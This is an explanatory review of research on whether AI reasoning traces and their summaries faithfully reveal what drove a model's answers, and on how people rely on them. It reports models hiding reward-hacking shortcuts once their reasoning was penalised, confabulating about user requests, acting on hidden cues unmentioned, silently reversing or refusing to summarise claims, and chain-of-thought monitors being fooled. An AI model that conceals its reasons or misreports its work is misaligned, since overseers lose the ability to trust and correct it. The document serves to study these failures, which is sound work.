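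The reasoning text can also include a false factor. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers asked a small reasoning model for a haiku about a quark while inserting the concept "antibiotic" into its internal state. In its trace, the model falsely wrote that the user had first asked for a quark and then corrected this to antibiotics. Even an accurate summary of this trace could therefore mislead its reader about what the user requested.

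### Silence and concealment

Mehta interprets a model's failure to mention a hint as deliberate omission. In the standard trials, models mentioned a hint unprompted only 20.7% of the time, but when Mehta asked after each answer whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. That question was leading, and when Mehta told models to check for hints in questions that contained none, they still reported one in 68.2% of trials. Mehta acknowledges that the 99.4% may therefore be inflated. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning did not significantly change how often they mentioned a hint unprompted (21.8%).

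A model may use a cue to compute its answer and never mention it, without intending to hide it, just as Boppana and colleagues could read answers inside the model before the text reached them. To conceal a cue on purpose, a model would need some control over what it writes in its trace. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, reports that the leading reasoning models had little such control. But *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control on the same benchmark, which didn't exist when that model came out.

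In Young's results, the traces tended to acknowledge the worst hints more often than innocent ones, nearly the opposite of what we would expect if models were hiding discreditable reasons. By the stricter count, the traces acknowledged unauthorized access 79.4% of the time, but the model's own supposed earlier answer, which is innocent, only 35.5% of the time. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

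In Thought Injection, the opposite was true of explanations addressed to the user. All three models disclosed the hateful reason less often than the mild one. Hao and colleagues examined the internal activity of the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, while it gave false explanations. That activity correlated more with a pattern associated with flattery (at most 0.56) than with one associated with dishonesty (at most 0.41). This is weak evidence of intent, but it fits the idea that models sanitize what they tell people more than what they write while working.

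It is also unclear whether traces are more likely to mention the cues that mattered most. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared acknowledgments of an authority's suggestion with an internal measure of how strongly the suggestion influenced the answer. It excluded two of 32 traces as ambiguous and found a correlation of 0.006 in the rest. Among the nine cases where the answer had changed, the correlation was 0.577, but with so few cases this could be due to chance.

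### What a penalty on written reasoning does

Developers can accidentally make a reasoning trace less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, such as by writing code that passes a test but doesn't solve the problem.

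Cheng quotes the figures from the accompanying safety report. They come from a small run that was not part of any production model. During the run, the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, so anyone judging the model by its written reasoning would have seen an improvement. But features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. If shortcuts increased by that much, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

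In a comparable run after Google hid the thoughts, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the change, although this is one small run and one comparison. OpenAI was worried about this effect in 2024 when it decided to hide its traces.

Keeping the penalty away from the reasoning trace doesn't guarantee that the trace will name what drove the answer, either. Young reports Chen and colleagues' finding that when training for results taught models to exploit a hint, the models mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Mentions held steady in Google's comparison run, so the effect must depend on the task or the training method, but nobody has established which.

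### When a driving factor reaches the trace

Most real influences are more like the purchasing manager's remark about Northfield than like a stolen answer key. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) tested such remarks on seven reasoning models. For example, a user choosing a flight mentions in passing that one airline has drawn criticism for its labour practices. In a second version, the user orders the model to act on this fact and hide that it did. Whenever the model's behaviour changed, GPT-5 was told which fact to look for and judged from the reasoning whether that fact had played a part.

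| Task | Detected when the cue was casual | Detected when the user ordered the model to act on it and hide it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday choices between two options | 16% | 62% |
| Ratings of essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 57% | 68% |
| Hard exam questions, with a pattern in the positions of earlier correct answers | 5% on average for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | 60% |
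| Choice of software library | 93% | 94% |

The order to hide the fact didn't work very well because the models discussed the order itself in their reasoning, while the casual remark contained no such order to discuss. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) notes that the two versions differ both in how direct they are and in whether they demand concealment, so the experiment can't show which difference made the influence easier to detect.

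Three of the seven models were Claude models, for which GPT-5 had only the summaries that Anthropic provides. A low rate for those models may reflect the summarizer as well as the trace. Summarization can't explain the whole gap, though, because GPT-5 had the full trace for the other four models, and none of those exceeded 40% either for everyday choices when the remark was casual.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland added a system prompt like one a developer might write to reduce bias, telling the models to focus on practical factors such as price and timing. With this prompt, the explanations left out the remark more often. Detection for everyday choices fell from 16% to 5%, although the remark changed the models' choices almost as often as before. In the rating tasks, a similar prompt reduced detection from 57% to 25%.

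Detection rose when the model needed several steps of reasoning to use the information. The researchers replaced the fact about the airline with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. One company operates the airline under licence, that company contracts out its ground handling, the contractor uses another firm, and so on to a last firm that withheld overtime pay. For everyday choices, detection rose from 12% to 51% on the cues that could take this form. In summaries of Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning, it rose from 6% to 76%, so Anthropic's summarizer evidently kept much of this material. Duzan and Cooper Stickland cite an earlier experiment by Emmons and colleagues in which unacknowledged influence disappeared when the model needed multi-step arithmetic to act on the cue.

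Reading traces is most useful when a model can't do a task without writing out the steps, because the steps then have to appear in the trace. The GPQA Diamond results for DeepSeek-R1 are consistent with this. As models improve, though, they can do more steps without writing them out. Most of the models had to write out the chain once it had six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have to until it had 15.

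OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without written steps and how well they control what they write. Better base models and some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase control over what is written. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

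In the benefits office, then, a model that had to calculate a claimant's income from several payslips and a table of allowances would probably write out the calculation, and any mistake in it would be visible in the trace. The model can use a postcode without calculating anything, so if the office tells it to consider only the documents, the postcode may decide the claim without appearing in the trace.

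## Comparisons of summaries with the reasoning they condense

Suppose the benefits office's model does write in its trace that the claimant's postcode counts against the claim. The caseworker sees only the summary, so she won't learn this unless the summarizer keeps the line. Some researchers look for such losses by comparing the trace and the summary directly. Others give the texts to readers and compare what they can work out from each.

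### What a summary adds for different readers

*How much does a reasoning summary reveal?* (Algaba, Carlon and colleagues, 2026) tested how well readers could predict whether a model's answer was correct from either its reasoning summary or its trace, with or without the prompt. According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), how much the summaries and traces helped varied substantially with whether the reader could see the prompt and how capable the reader was.

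Some invented figures show how this could happen. A strong reader who sees the question can often solve it, and so might judge the answer correctly 85% of the time with no reasoning to read, 87% with the summary and 90% with the trace. The summary gives this reader two fifths of the improvement that the trace does. A weaker reader who can't solve the question might start at 60% and do better with the summary (70%) than with the trace (68%), because the trace is hard to follow. If the question is hidden, even the strong reader has to depend on the text. A test with one kind of reader therefore can't establish how much a summary reveals in general.

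In *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) evaluated 90,000 traces from 12 reasoning models, partly by how useful the traces were to weaker models. Traces from the highest-performing models ranked among the lowest for legibility. Summaries may therefore become more useful, as models improve, to people who can't follow the full traces.

Predicting whether an answer is correct also differs from finding out what drove the answer. Yeadon and colleagues point out that a reader who judges many questions may predict correctness well by recognizing the hard ones. A summary that mentioned only that the problem took several attempts would help this reader, even though it named none of the factors that drove the answer.

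Outside mathematics, the wording of a trace reveals little about whether its answer is right. *CoRA* (2026) tried to predict correctness from surface features of the language in traces. Its score is the chance that a trace with a correct answer ranks above one with a wrong answer, so guessing scores 0.50. Many scores on medical and science questions were between 0.50 and 0.60. Wording predicted correctness better on maths questions, where one model's score rose from 0.592 to 0.741 after the paper's own training method, which is meant to make a model's confidence match its stated reasons.

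*Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) looked for similar signals in the summaries themselves. It scored them on eleven features, including concern about whether references were authentic, and checked whether the references could be verified. More summaries scored strongly on several of these features at high reasoning effort, but stronger scores did not consistently go with better verification. Concern about fake references in a summary is therefore weak evidence that the references are real.

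Yeadon and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed only what its reader knew. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answer 79 hard physics questions in numbered steps, which produced 237 solutions. The solutions were part of the models' replies, so they were written for a reader, as summaries are. Physicists and AI models marked the first false step, if any, in each solution. Eight models acting as monitors then judged whether each solution contained an error.

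The monitors averaged 0.637 without access to the correct answer and 0.796 with it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect score. The improvement in catching errors came from solutions that ended in a wrong answer, which a monitor can catch by comparing that answer with the correct one. In the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite a false step, the monitors caught no more errors with the correct answer than without it, and possibly slightly fewer.

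Next, the researchers gave seven of the monitors false answers and presented them as correct. When the false answer matched a solution's own wrong conclusion, the monitors flagged errors 39 percentage points less often than when they had no answer. Claude Fable 5 went from flagging 83% of these faulty solutions to 19%. When the false answer contradicted a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the monitor blamed a step in the middle of the solution.

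A reader who trusts an answer may therefore overlook flaws in the reasons given for it. This is a problem for summaries because they usually appear beside an answer. A caseworker who already thinks the claim should be refused will have trouble noticing that the summary gives a poor reason. However, the monitors were all models, so the effect on people could be larger or smaller.

### Whether a summarizer can know which steps mattered

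A summarizer has to decide what to keep, and to judge that choice, researchers need a measure of which steps were important. Du and colleagues define a step's importance as the change in expected success from including it. Success can mean reaching the correct answer. When the aim is to explain what the model did, it means reaching the same answer as in the original run, whether or not that answer was correct. In symbols,

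A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the chance of success from the text so far, s, and Q(s,a) is the chance after adding the step a.

For example, the benefits office could cut a trace just before a sentence about the claimant's district and let the model finish 50 times. Suppose the model refuses the claim in 30 of those runs, or 60%. The office then repeats this with the sentence left in, and the model refuses in 45 runs, or 90%. The sentence's importance is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. If the next sentence states the rule on payslips and the model still refuses in 45 of 50 runs with that sentence included, its importance is zero.

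Chance also affects these figures. With 50 runs on each side, the standard error of the difference in the example is about 8 percentage points, so the office could trust a difference of 30 points but not one of 10. To account for chance, Du and colleagues looked for lasting shifts across neighbouring steps. They called a step consequential only if there was at least a 95% probability that it had moved the chance of success by more than 10 points.

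A step can have zero importance, meaning that it doesn't change the expected outcome, and still be logically necessary. For example, a strong model evaluating a logical expression may reach the right result from any point in its trace because it will work out any missing part anyway, but the argument would still fail without some of the steps. A short summary may not have room for both the steps a reader needs to check the argument and the steps that affected the decision.

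The earlier results from Du and colleagues showed that consequential steps are hard to recognize from the text, even for models trained to find them. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained models rated most important, 55 to 60% were consequential in solutions with wrong answers, compared with only 8 to 16% in solutions with correct answers. Some of the success on wrong answers may be because the consequential step is often the line that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

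Judges without special training tended to improve with size, so a frontier model might outperform the best one in the experiment, which had 27 billion parameters. But after training, the smallest model did about as well as that one. This suggests that the text contains little information about which steps mattered in a correct solution. The main results come from a small model working on maths problems with its reasoning mode off.

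Sometimes no step in the trace is consequential. Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most people thought the writer was in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting the opposite. The model gave the answer the cue suggested 95% of the time with the cue and 37% without it. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. In most cases, the cue had fixed the answer before the reasoning began, and even a sentence that mentioned the cue made no difference to the outcome. A good summary of such a trace would name the cue, but a summarizer looking for a turning point in the reasoning would not find one.

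People also have trouble identifying how the steps of a trace depend on one another. For *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on simple school maths problems. They deleted one sentence at a time, had the model regenerate a later "target" sentence, and recorded whether its meaning changed. They then showed 80 university graduates the trace up to the target sentence and four earlier sentences, only one of which would change the target if removed, and asked them to identify that one.

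Participants answered 50 such questions and were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The best participant scored 48%. Neither a technical background nor spending longer on a question made a significant difference. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same option, but that option was correct only 40% of the time. Participants scored 37.8% on the DeepSeek-R1 traces and 20.9%, which is below chance, on the Qwen3-32B traces.

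One question shows why the test was so difficult. A runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a reader might reasonably choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint. The model can still get the length from the prompt after the researchers delete it from the trace, but it begins the next sentence differently without the remark about breaking the problem down.

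So the test measures what changes the next sentence, which may have no effect on the answer. Both models solved all of these problems, and many of the dependencies may have been quirks of wording. The result shows that people can't reliably reconstruct how a trace developed by reading it, so having a person compare the summary with the trace is an unreliable way to check whether the summary kept the right steps. It doesn't show that people would miss a detail such as a postcode in a trace.

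A summarizer can remove repetition without solving this problem. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) measures how much of each step's information about the answer repeats earlier steps. For three models, average repetition correlated strongly with the length of the reasoning. A summary a tenth as long as its trace may therefore lose much less than nine tenths of the useful information, particularly when the trace is long.

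### Errors in summaries of ordinary text and of reasoning

Models still make mistakes when they summarize ordinary documents. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models. The material included long documents, science news, sets of documents, and legal texts in 24 languages. In blind comparisons, human judges ranked the human summary above a given model's between 66% and 90% of the time.

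The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness on a five-point scale, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human writers for coherence. The human summaries also did better when checked against outside sources, particularly on claims that involved reasoning or synthesis. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but the pattern is a concern for reasoning summaries because traces consist mostly of such claims, and readers can't tell from a fluent summary that it contains an error.

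*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) found a similar trade-off among prompting methods for summarization. The closer a method's summaries were to human reference summaries, the less faithful they tended to be to the source (correlation −0.685). GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, produced the most faithful summaries on the paper's automatic measures. A provider that summarizes with a smaller, faster model might not get summaries as faithful.

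Some habits that make a model worse at summarizing articles may help when it summarizes reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that models followed the order of the source more closely than human writers, who rearranged material to make a better argument. Zeweniuk, Ernst and Cheung, in *Beyond Paraphrasing*, found that human summaries often contain information the writer inferred from the source, while system-generated summaries rarely contain it. An inference may improve a news summary, but in a reasoning summary it could introduce a reason the model never considered. Keeping the original order also preserves any evidence that a decision came before its justification.

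*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared commercial summaries with the hidden reasoning behind them and found that some presented a hedged recollection as a definite value, or a check as a derivation. Both errors make an answer look better supported than it is.

Such errors can appear even when every fact in the summary is correct. *Danus* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that proves mathematical results, stores each verified fact separately, and then writes the facts up as a paper. The paper can still be wrong "at the seams", because turning the facts into prose creates shortcuts and links that nobody has checked. In the benefits office, a trace might record on one page that two payslips are missing and on another that the claim should fail. If the summarizer writes that the claim fails *because* two payslips are missing, it has taken both facts from the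 trace but added the connection itself.

A summary can misrepresent the reasoning when the trace doesn't support its own answer. For *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), researchers read 697 traces in which models had counted items incorrectly. In 434 of them (62%), the number in the answer could not be derived from the visible reasoning. In another trace, the model stopped counting at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct. A summary reporting that the model had counted 198 items would give the right number but a false account of the reasoning, since a faithful one would have to report that the model gave up counting.

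The summarizer's instructions can make this kind of honesty more or less likely. *ODSA* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a model to extract another model's reasoning "faithfully rather than improve" it, and to mark unsupported claims as "(asserted)". A summary that follows this prompt should flag the figure of 198. It might still omit the failed count, because the prompt also instructs the model to leave out abandoned attempts unless ruling them out is part of the argument. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) used a simpler prompt, requesting "key events and outcomes" in fewer than 250 words. The summarizer must then decide which events are key, a task that models performed poorly in experiments by Du and colleagues.

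Counting the errors in a summary does not alone show how much they matter. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) trains a model to condense its own reasoning so that it can continue from the shorter version. It measures the share of source items kept in the summary, and separately counts summary items that are absent from the source or conflict with it. It also counts summaries cut off by a length limit. These measures distinguish omissions from inventions, but they give every item the same weight. A summary of a 20-item benefits trace that omits only the postcode keeps 95% of the items but leaves out the factor that drove the decision.

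### Material that a summarizer's training disfavors

Some omissions follow from how developers train the summarizer. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models summarize a document less faithfully when they disagree with it. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of nearly identical documents. Each document presented a claim as the finding of a large study by several institutions, but one document in each pair contained a claim the model would accept and the other contained a conflicting claim. The pairs covered health misinformation, social bias, facts, mathematics and matters of opinion.

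The paper's main measure, the FaithGap, is the rate of faithful summaries for claims the model accepts minus the rate for claims it rejects. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer. Under this strict standard, changing "confirmed" to "claims" counts as a failure, and so does openly refusing to summarize.

All 22 model versions had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and faithfully summarized only 66.7% of the documents it disagreed with. Larger models in the same family generally had larger gaps. The gaps were close to zero on matters of opinion, where the models had no firm belief.

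Some failures are easier for readers to notice than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mainly refused, so readers could tell that something was missing. A version of the open-weight model Tulu 3 often reversed the claim without warning. Its developers had released intermediate versions, so Zahraei and colleagues could see when this behaviour appeared. After training on example answers, the 70-billion-parameter version silently reversed 6.2% of the safety-related claims it disagreed with. After the next stage, which trained it to prefer one answer over another, it reversed 46.9%. The rate of hedged summaries rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

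Asking the models to reason first did not solve the problem, and in some cases it widened the gap, which grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points for Llama 3.1 70B. Prompts designed to reduce the problem were also insufficient, which suggests that a provider can't rely on instructing a model to be faithful.

These results may apply to reasoning summaries. If a trace in the benefits office contains the remark that people from a certain district tend to cheat, a summarizer trained to avoid repeating social prejudice might soften or drop it, although an auditor needs to see it. A summarizer might also correct a false calculation in a trace without saying so, which would hide the mistake that led to the decision. In the experiment, models sometimes overrode a source in a similar way, by solving the problem themselves and reporting their own answer.

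The experiment is only indirect evidence about commercial summarizers. It used documents of about 264 words that made claims about the world, whereas a reasoning summarizer reports what another model wrote, and its provider may have trained it for that purpose. Summarizers also pass on some unflattering material. In Duzan and Cooper Stickland's experiment, summaries of Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning often revealed that a firm's failure to pay overtime had influenced the model's choice. But that fact reflected badly on the firm, and repeating it would not conflict with a summarizer's training as repeating a prejudice might.

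### What student models learn from summaries

O'Shei also reports on an OpenAI experiment with two student models, in which the student trained on exact traces generally did better than the one trained on high-level summaries. The summaries may have left out practice in checking and correcting work, rather than driving factors.

A summary could also keep every technique a student needs for fixing software but omit the user's remark that led the model to choose one repair over another. OpenAI's comparison would not detect that omission if both repairs passed the test.

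How useful a shortened trace is for training also depends on how it was compressed. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) shortened traces before using them to train smaller models, because full traces are expensive to learn from and encourage the smaller models to write too much. Two models cut the traces to between 8.6% and 21.0% of their original length. Those shortened traces were meant for training, whereas OpenAI's summaries were meant for users to read. Two texts of the same length can therefore preserve different parts of a trace, and a measure of compression can't show which parts are missing.

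### Empty summaries

Sometimes the provider returns no summary. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.4 to predict how the European Court of Human Rights would rule in 30 recent cases about freedom of expression. One of their three prompts gave little guidance, another contained a legal expert's step-by-step method, and the third had the model work out a method from the court's own guide. The model then had to write a legal assessment and decide whether the state had violated the right.

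| Prompt | Reasoning tokens billed, on average | Tokens in the visible assessment, on average | Empty summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little guidance | 1,709 | 1,341 | 50% |
| Expert's method | 2,016 | 963 | 20% |
| Method from the court's guide | 3,550 | 1,230 | 7% |

Google's explanation that a summary may be empty when a model has done little reasoning doesn't fit these results well. Even with the first prompt, GPT-5.4 used more tokens for its reasoning than for the assessment, yet half of the summaries were empty. The share of empty summaries fell as reasoning increased, but the prompts also differed in other ways, and the last one ran at a higher effort setting. High effort also produced slightly more non-empty summaries in the study of GPT-5.5's references, 899 compared with 862.

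Raina and colleagues evaluated the legal assessments rather than the summaries they received, because they regarded the summaries as at most a compressed and possibly unfaithful digest of the reasoning. Law students rated the assessments written with the expert's method as more thorough than those written with little guidance, by 4.45 to 3.95 on a five-point scale. But the model's predictions were no more accurate with the expert's method, matching the court's ruling 77% of the time, compared with 82% with little guidance, a difference of one case. Always predicting a violation would also have been right 77% of the time.

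An empty summary gives a lawyer no false reasons, but the lawyer may instead treat the visible assessment as a record of how the model reached its prediction. The assessment is part of the answer, and the model wrote it to satisfy the prompt's request for a legal argument. It may leave out the factor that drove the prediction, and the lawyer has no summary to compare it with.

Excluding empty summaries could also skew research on faithfulness. A study of GPT-5.4's summaries that did so here would lose half of the cases with little guidance but only 7% of the cases that used the court's guide. Its result would mostly describe cases in which the model had detailed instructions, and might not reflect what lawyers see when they simply ask a question.

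## Experiments on people who read reasoning summaries

A reasoning summary can affect not only its reader's trust and reliance but also how well the reader tells right answers from wrong ones, which psychologists call *discrimination*. A caseworker who approves every refusal the benefits office's model proposes shows no discrimination in this sense, because she treats sound and unsound refusals alike.

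Two experiments from May 2026 showed lay readers real reasoning summaries. Fernandes and colleagues measured trust and performance in a large group. The other, smaller experiment counted how often readers accepted right and wrong answers.

### Ten problems from a law-school admission test

Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 adults in the United States ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In one, participants had to find the statement that most nearly parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. Each problem appeared on the left of the screen, and a chat with an AI model appeared on the right. Participants had to consult the model at least once per problem and could ask it as many questions as they liked. They then answered the problem and rated their confidence in their answer.

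In the experiment, 187 people saw only the model's answer, and 189 saw a reasoning summary followed by the answer. The remaining 183 saw the full reasoning trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the models had scored exactly 5 out of 10, so a participant who copied every answer would score about 5.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
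| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems participants thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Average confidence in each answer, out of 100 | 80.7 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The cleanest comparison is between people who saw the summary and people who saw only the answer, because both groups used GPT-5. On average, summary readers solved 0.07 fewer problems out of ten. Given how much scores varied within each group, the true effect probably lies between 0.37 fewer and 0.23 more, so a summary might still help a little.

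The low score for full traces is harder to interpret, because the experiment can't show that the length of the trace caused it. This group used a different model, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, because OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's traces. The two models had the same overall score on these problems, but they may have differed in style and in the kinds of mistakes they made. The button was another difference. Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have helped by giving people time to form their own view before they saw the model's, but it also let them move on without looking at the answer.

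A score out of ten also doesn't show how much participants relied on the model. Suppose the summary readers accepted all five of its right answers. To average 6.11, they must also have solved 1.11 of the five problems it got wrong, so they didn't simply copy it. But they could also have accepted only four of the right answers and solved 2.11 of the other problems. If a summary made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, the average could stay the same while overreliance rose.

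### More trust, but no better self-knowledge

Summaries and full traces raised trust by about the same amount. Participants who read full traces solved the fewest problems, yet they trusted the model more than those who saw only its answers. Participants also found the model more interesting and exciting when it showed its reasoning. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated it 1.31 with summaries, 1.32 with full traces, and 0.73 with answers alone.

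All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. People who saw only the answer overestimated their score by 1.74 problems, those who saw summaries by 1.96 and those who saw full traces by 2.44. The difference between summaries and the answer alone could easily be due to chance. The full-trace group overestimated most because it solved fewer problems. Within each group, people's estimates were almost unrelated to their scores, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.10, although the researchers had promised 40 pence for an exact estimate.

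Confidence in individual answers was only slightly more informative. Summary readers were about 6 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and the gap was much the same for people who saw only the answer. The paper also reports a *Brier score*, which treats each confidence rating as a probability and averages the squared distance from the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The average scores were 0.289 for the answer alone, 0.296 for summaries and 0.342 for full traces, all worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always reporting 50%.

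Fernandes and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the exchange more appealing, and that people take this as evidence that they did well. In their statistical model, appeal predicted overestimation even when they controlled for trust, while trust added little when they controlled for appeal. This is suggestive at best, because trust and appeal were closely correlated (0.65), which makes their effects hard to separate. Participants also rated the model's appeal after estimating their own scores, and someone who thinks the test went well may remember it as more enjoyable. For summaries, there was also hardly any extra overestimation to explain.

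Participants who said that they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking when working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. The correlations were only 0.15 to 0.18, but they would have been negative if the questionnaire identified careful readers. A benefits office would therefore learn little about how carefully its caseworkers read by asking whether they check the model's reasoning.

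Among participants who read summaries, 28.6% said they had formed their own answer first and then compared it with the model's, versus 20.8% of those who read full traces. Summary readers were also less likely to say they had used the model mainly as a source of answers (27.5% versus 35.3%). Both differences favour summaries, but they are small enough to be due to chance. About a tenth of the people with full traces found them a burden, and one asked the model to "dumb it down" and shorten its reasoning.

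Summaries didn't save time in this experiment. Sessions lasted 43 minutes on average with the answer alone, 51 minutes with the full trace and 59 minutes with the summary. Part of the extra time came from three rating questions per problem that only the trace and summary groups had to answer. Because both groups answered them, these questions don't explain why summary readers took longer than trace readers.

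### Acceptance of right and wrong answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* counted acceptance of right answers separately from acceptance of wrong ones. Each participant saw eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were correct. The researchers recruited high-school graduates because they wanted people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

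Five groups of 25 people took part. One saw only the answer, one also saw DeepSeek-R1's full trace, and one saw a summary of the trace in fewer than 250 words. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, wrote the summaries. The other two groups read post-hoc explanations by DeepSeek-V3, which received the problem and the answer but not the trace. One of these groups read arguments that the answer was correct, and the other read reasons for and against it.

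The paper defines *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

False trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted.

False trust measures reliance, since it depends on what people accept rather than what they feel. When half the answers are wrong, the two acceptance rates are enough to calculate it. Summary readers accepted 66.0% of the right answers and 51.0% of the wrong ones, so their false trust was 51.0 ÷ (66.0 + 51.0), or 43.6%.

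| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

These figures contradict some of the paper's main claims. False trust was highest with the answer alone, but the introduction states that adding traces or post-hoc explanations significantly increased it. The paper acknowledges the actual result in a footnote and attributes it to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but the researchers had recruited people with limited knowledge for all five groups.

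Summaries, full traces, and arguments for and against each led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones, although full traces lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only 0.2 points. The paper also claims, incorrectly, that only arguments for and against had both effects. Its claim that one-sided arguments are persuasive is better supported, since readers of those arguments accepted the most wrong answers.

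False trust also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model were right 90% of the time and readers of its summaries accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, only about 8% of the answers they accepted would be wrong, even though they would be no better at spotting errors.

### Separating discrimination from willingness to accept

A measure from signal detection theory, *d′* ("d prime"), avoids this problem. The theory assumes that each answer gives the reader some feeling that it is correct, and that the strength of this feeling follows one bell curve for right answers and another, with a lower average, for wrong ones. The reader accepts an answer when the feeling passes a threshold. A lower threshold makes the reader accept more answers of both kinds, while better discrimination moves the two curves apart.

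To calculate d′, we convert each acceptance rate into a position on the standard normal curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then subtract:

d′ = z(right answers accepted) − z(wrong answers accepted).

The function z converts a percentage to the point on the curve with that share of the area below it. For summary readers, 66.0% corresponds to 0.412 and 51.0% to 0.025, so d′, the difference between them, is about 0.39. A reader who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0, and one who accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1. The average of the two points measures the reader's general willingness to accept answers.

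| What participants saw with the answer | Discrimination (d′) | Willingness to accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Full trace | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Arguments for the answer | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Taken at face value, the numbers are more favourable to reasoning than the paper's interpretation of them. People were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones with every kind of explanation than with none. Full traces and one-sided arguments also made people more willing to accept answers in general, but summaries hardly did.

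However, the experiment is too small to establish this. Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgments (25 people with four answers each), so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The margin for a difference between two groups is about 14 points. Summaries changed acceptance of wrong answers by 3 points and acceptance of right answers by 6, both well within that margin.

Even the largest gap in d′, between the full trace and the answer alone, is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The rise in acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 75.0% with full traces is slightly larger than its margin of error. But it's the most striking of many possible comparisons, and several judgments by one person provide less evidence than the same number by different people. The paper's acceptance rates also imply that summary readers judged 57.5% of answers correctly, slightly more than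 the 56.2% the paper reports.

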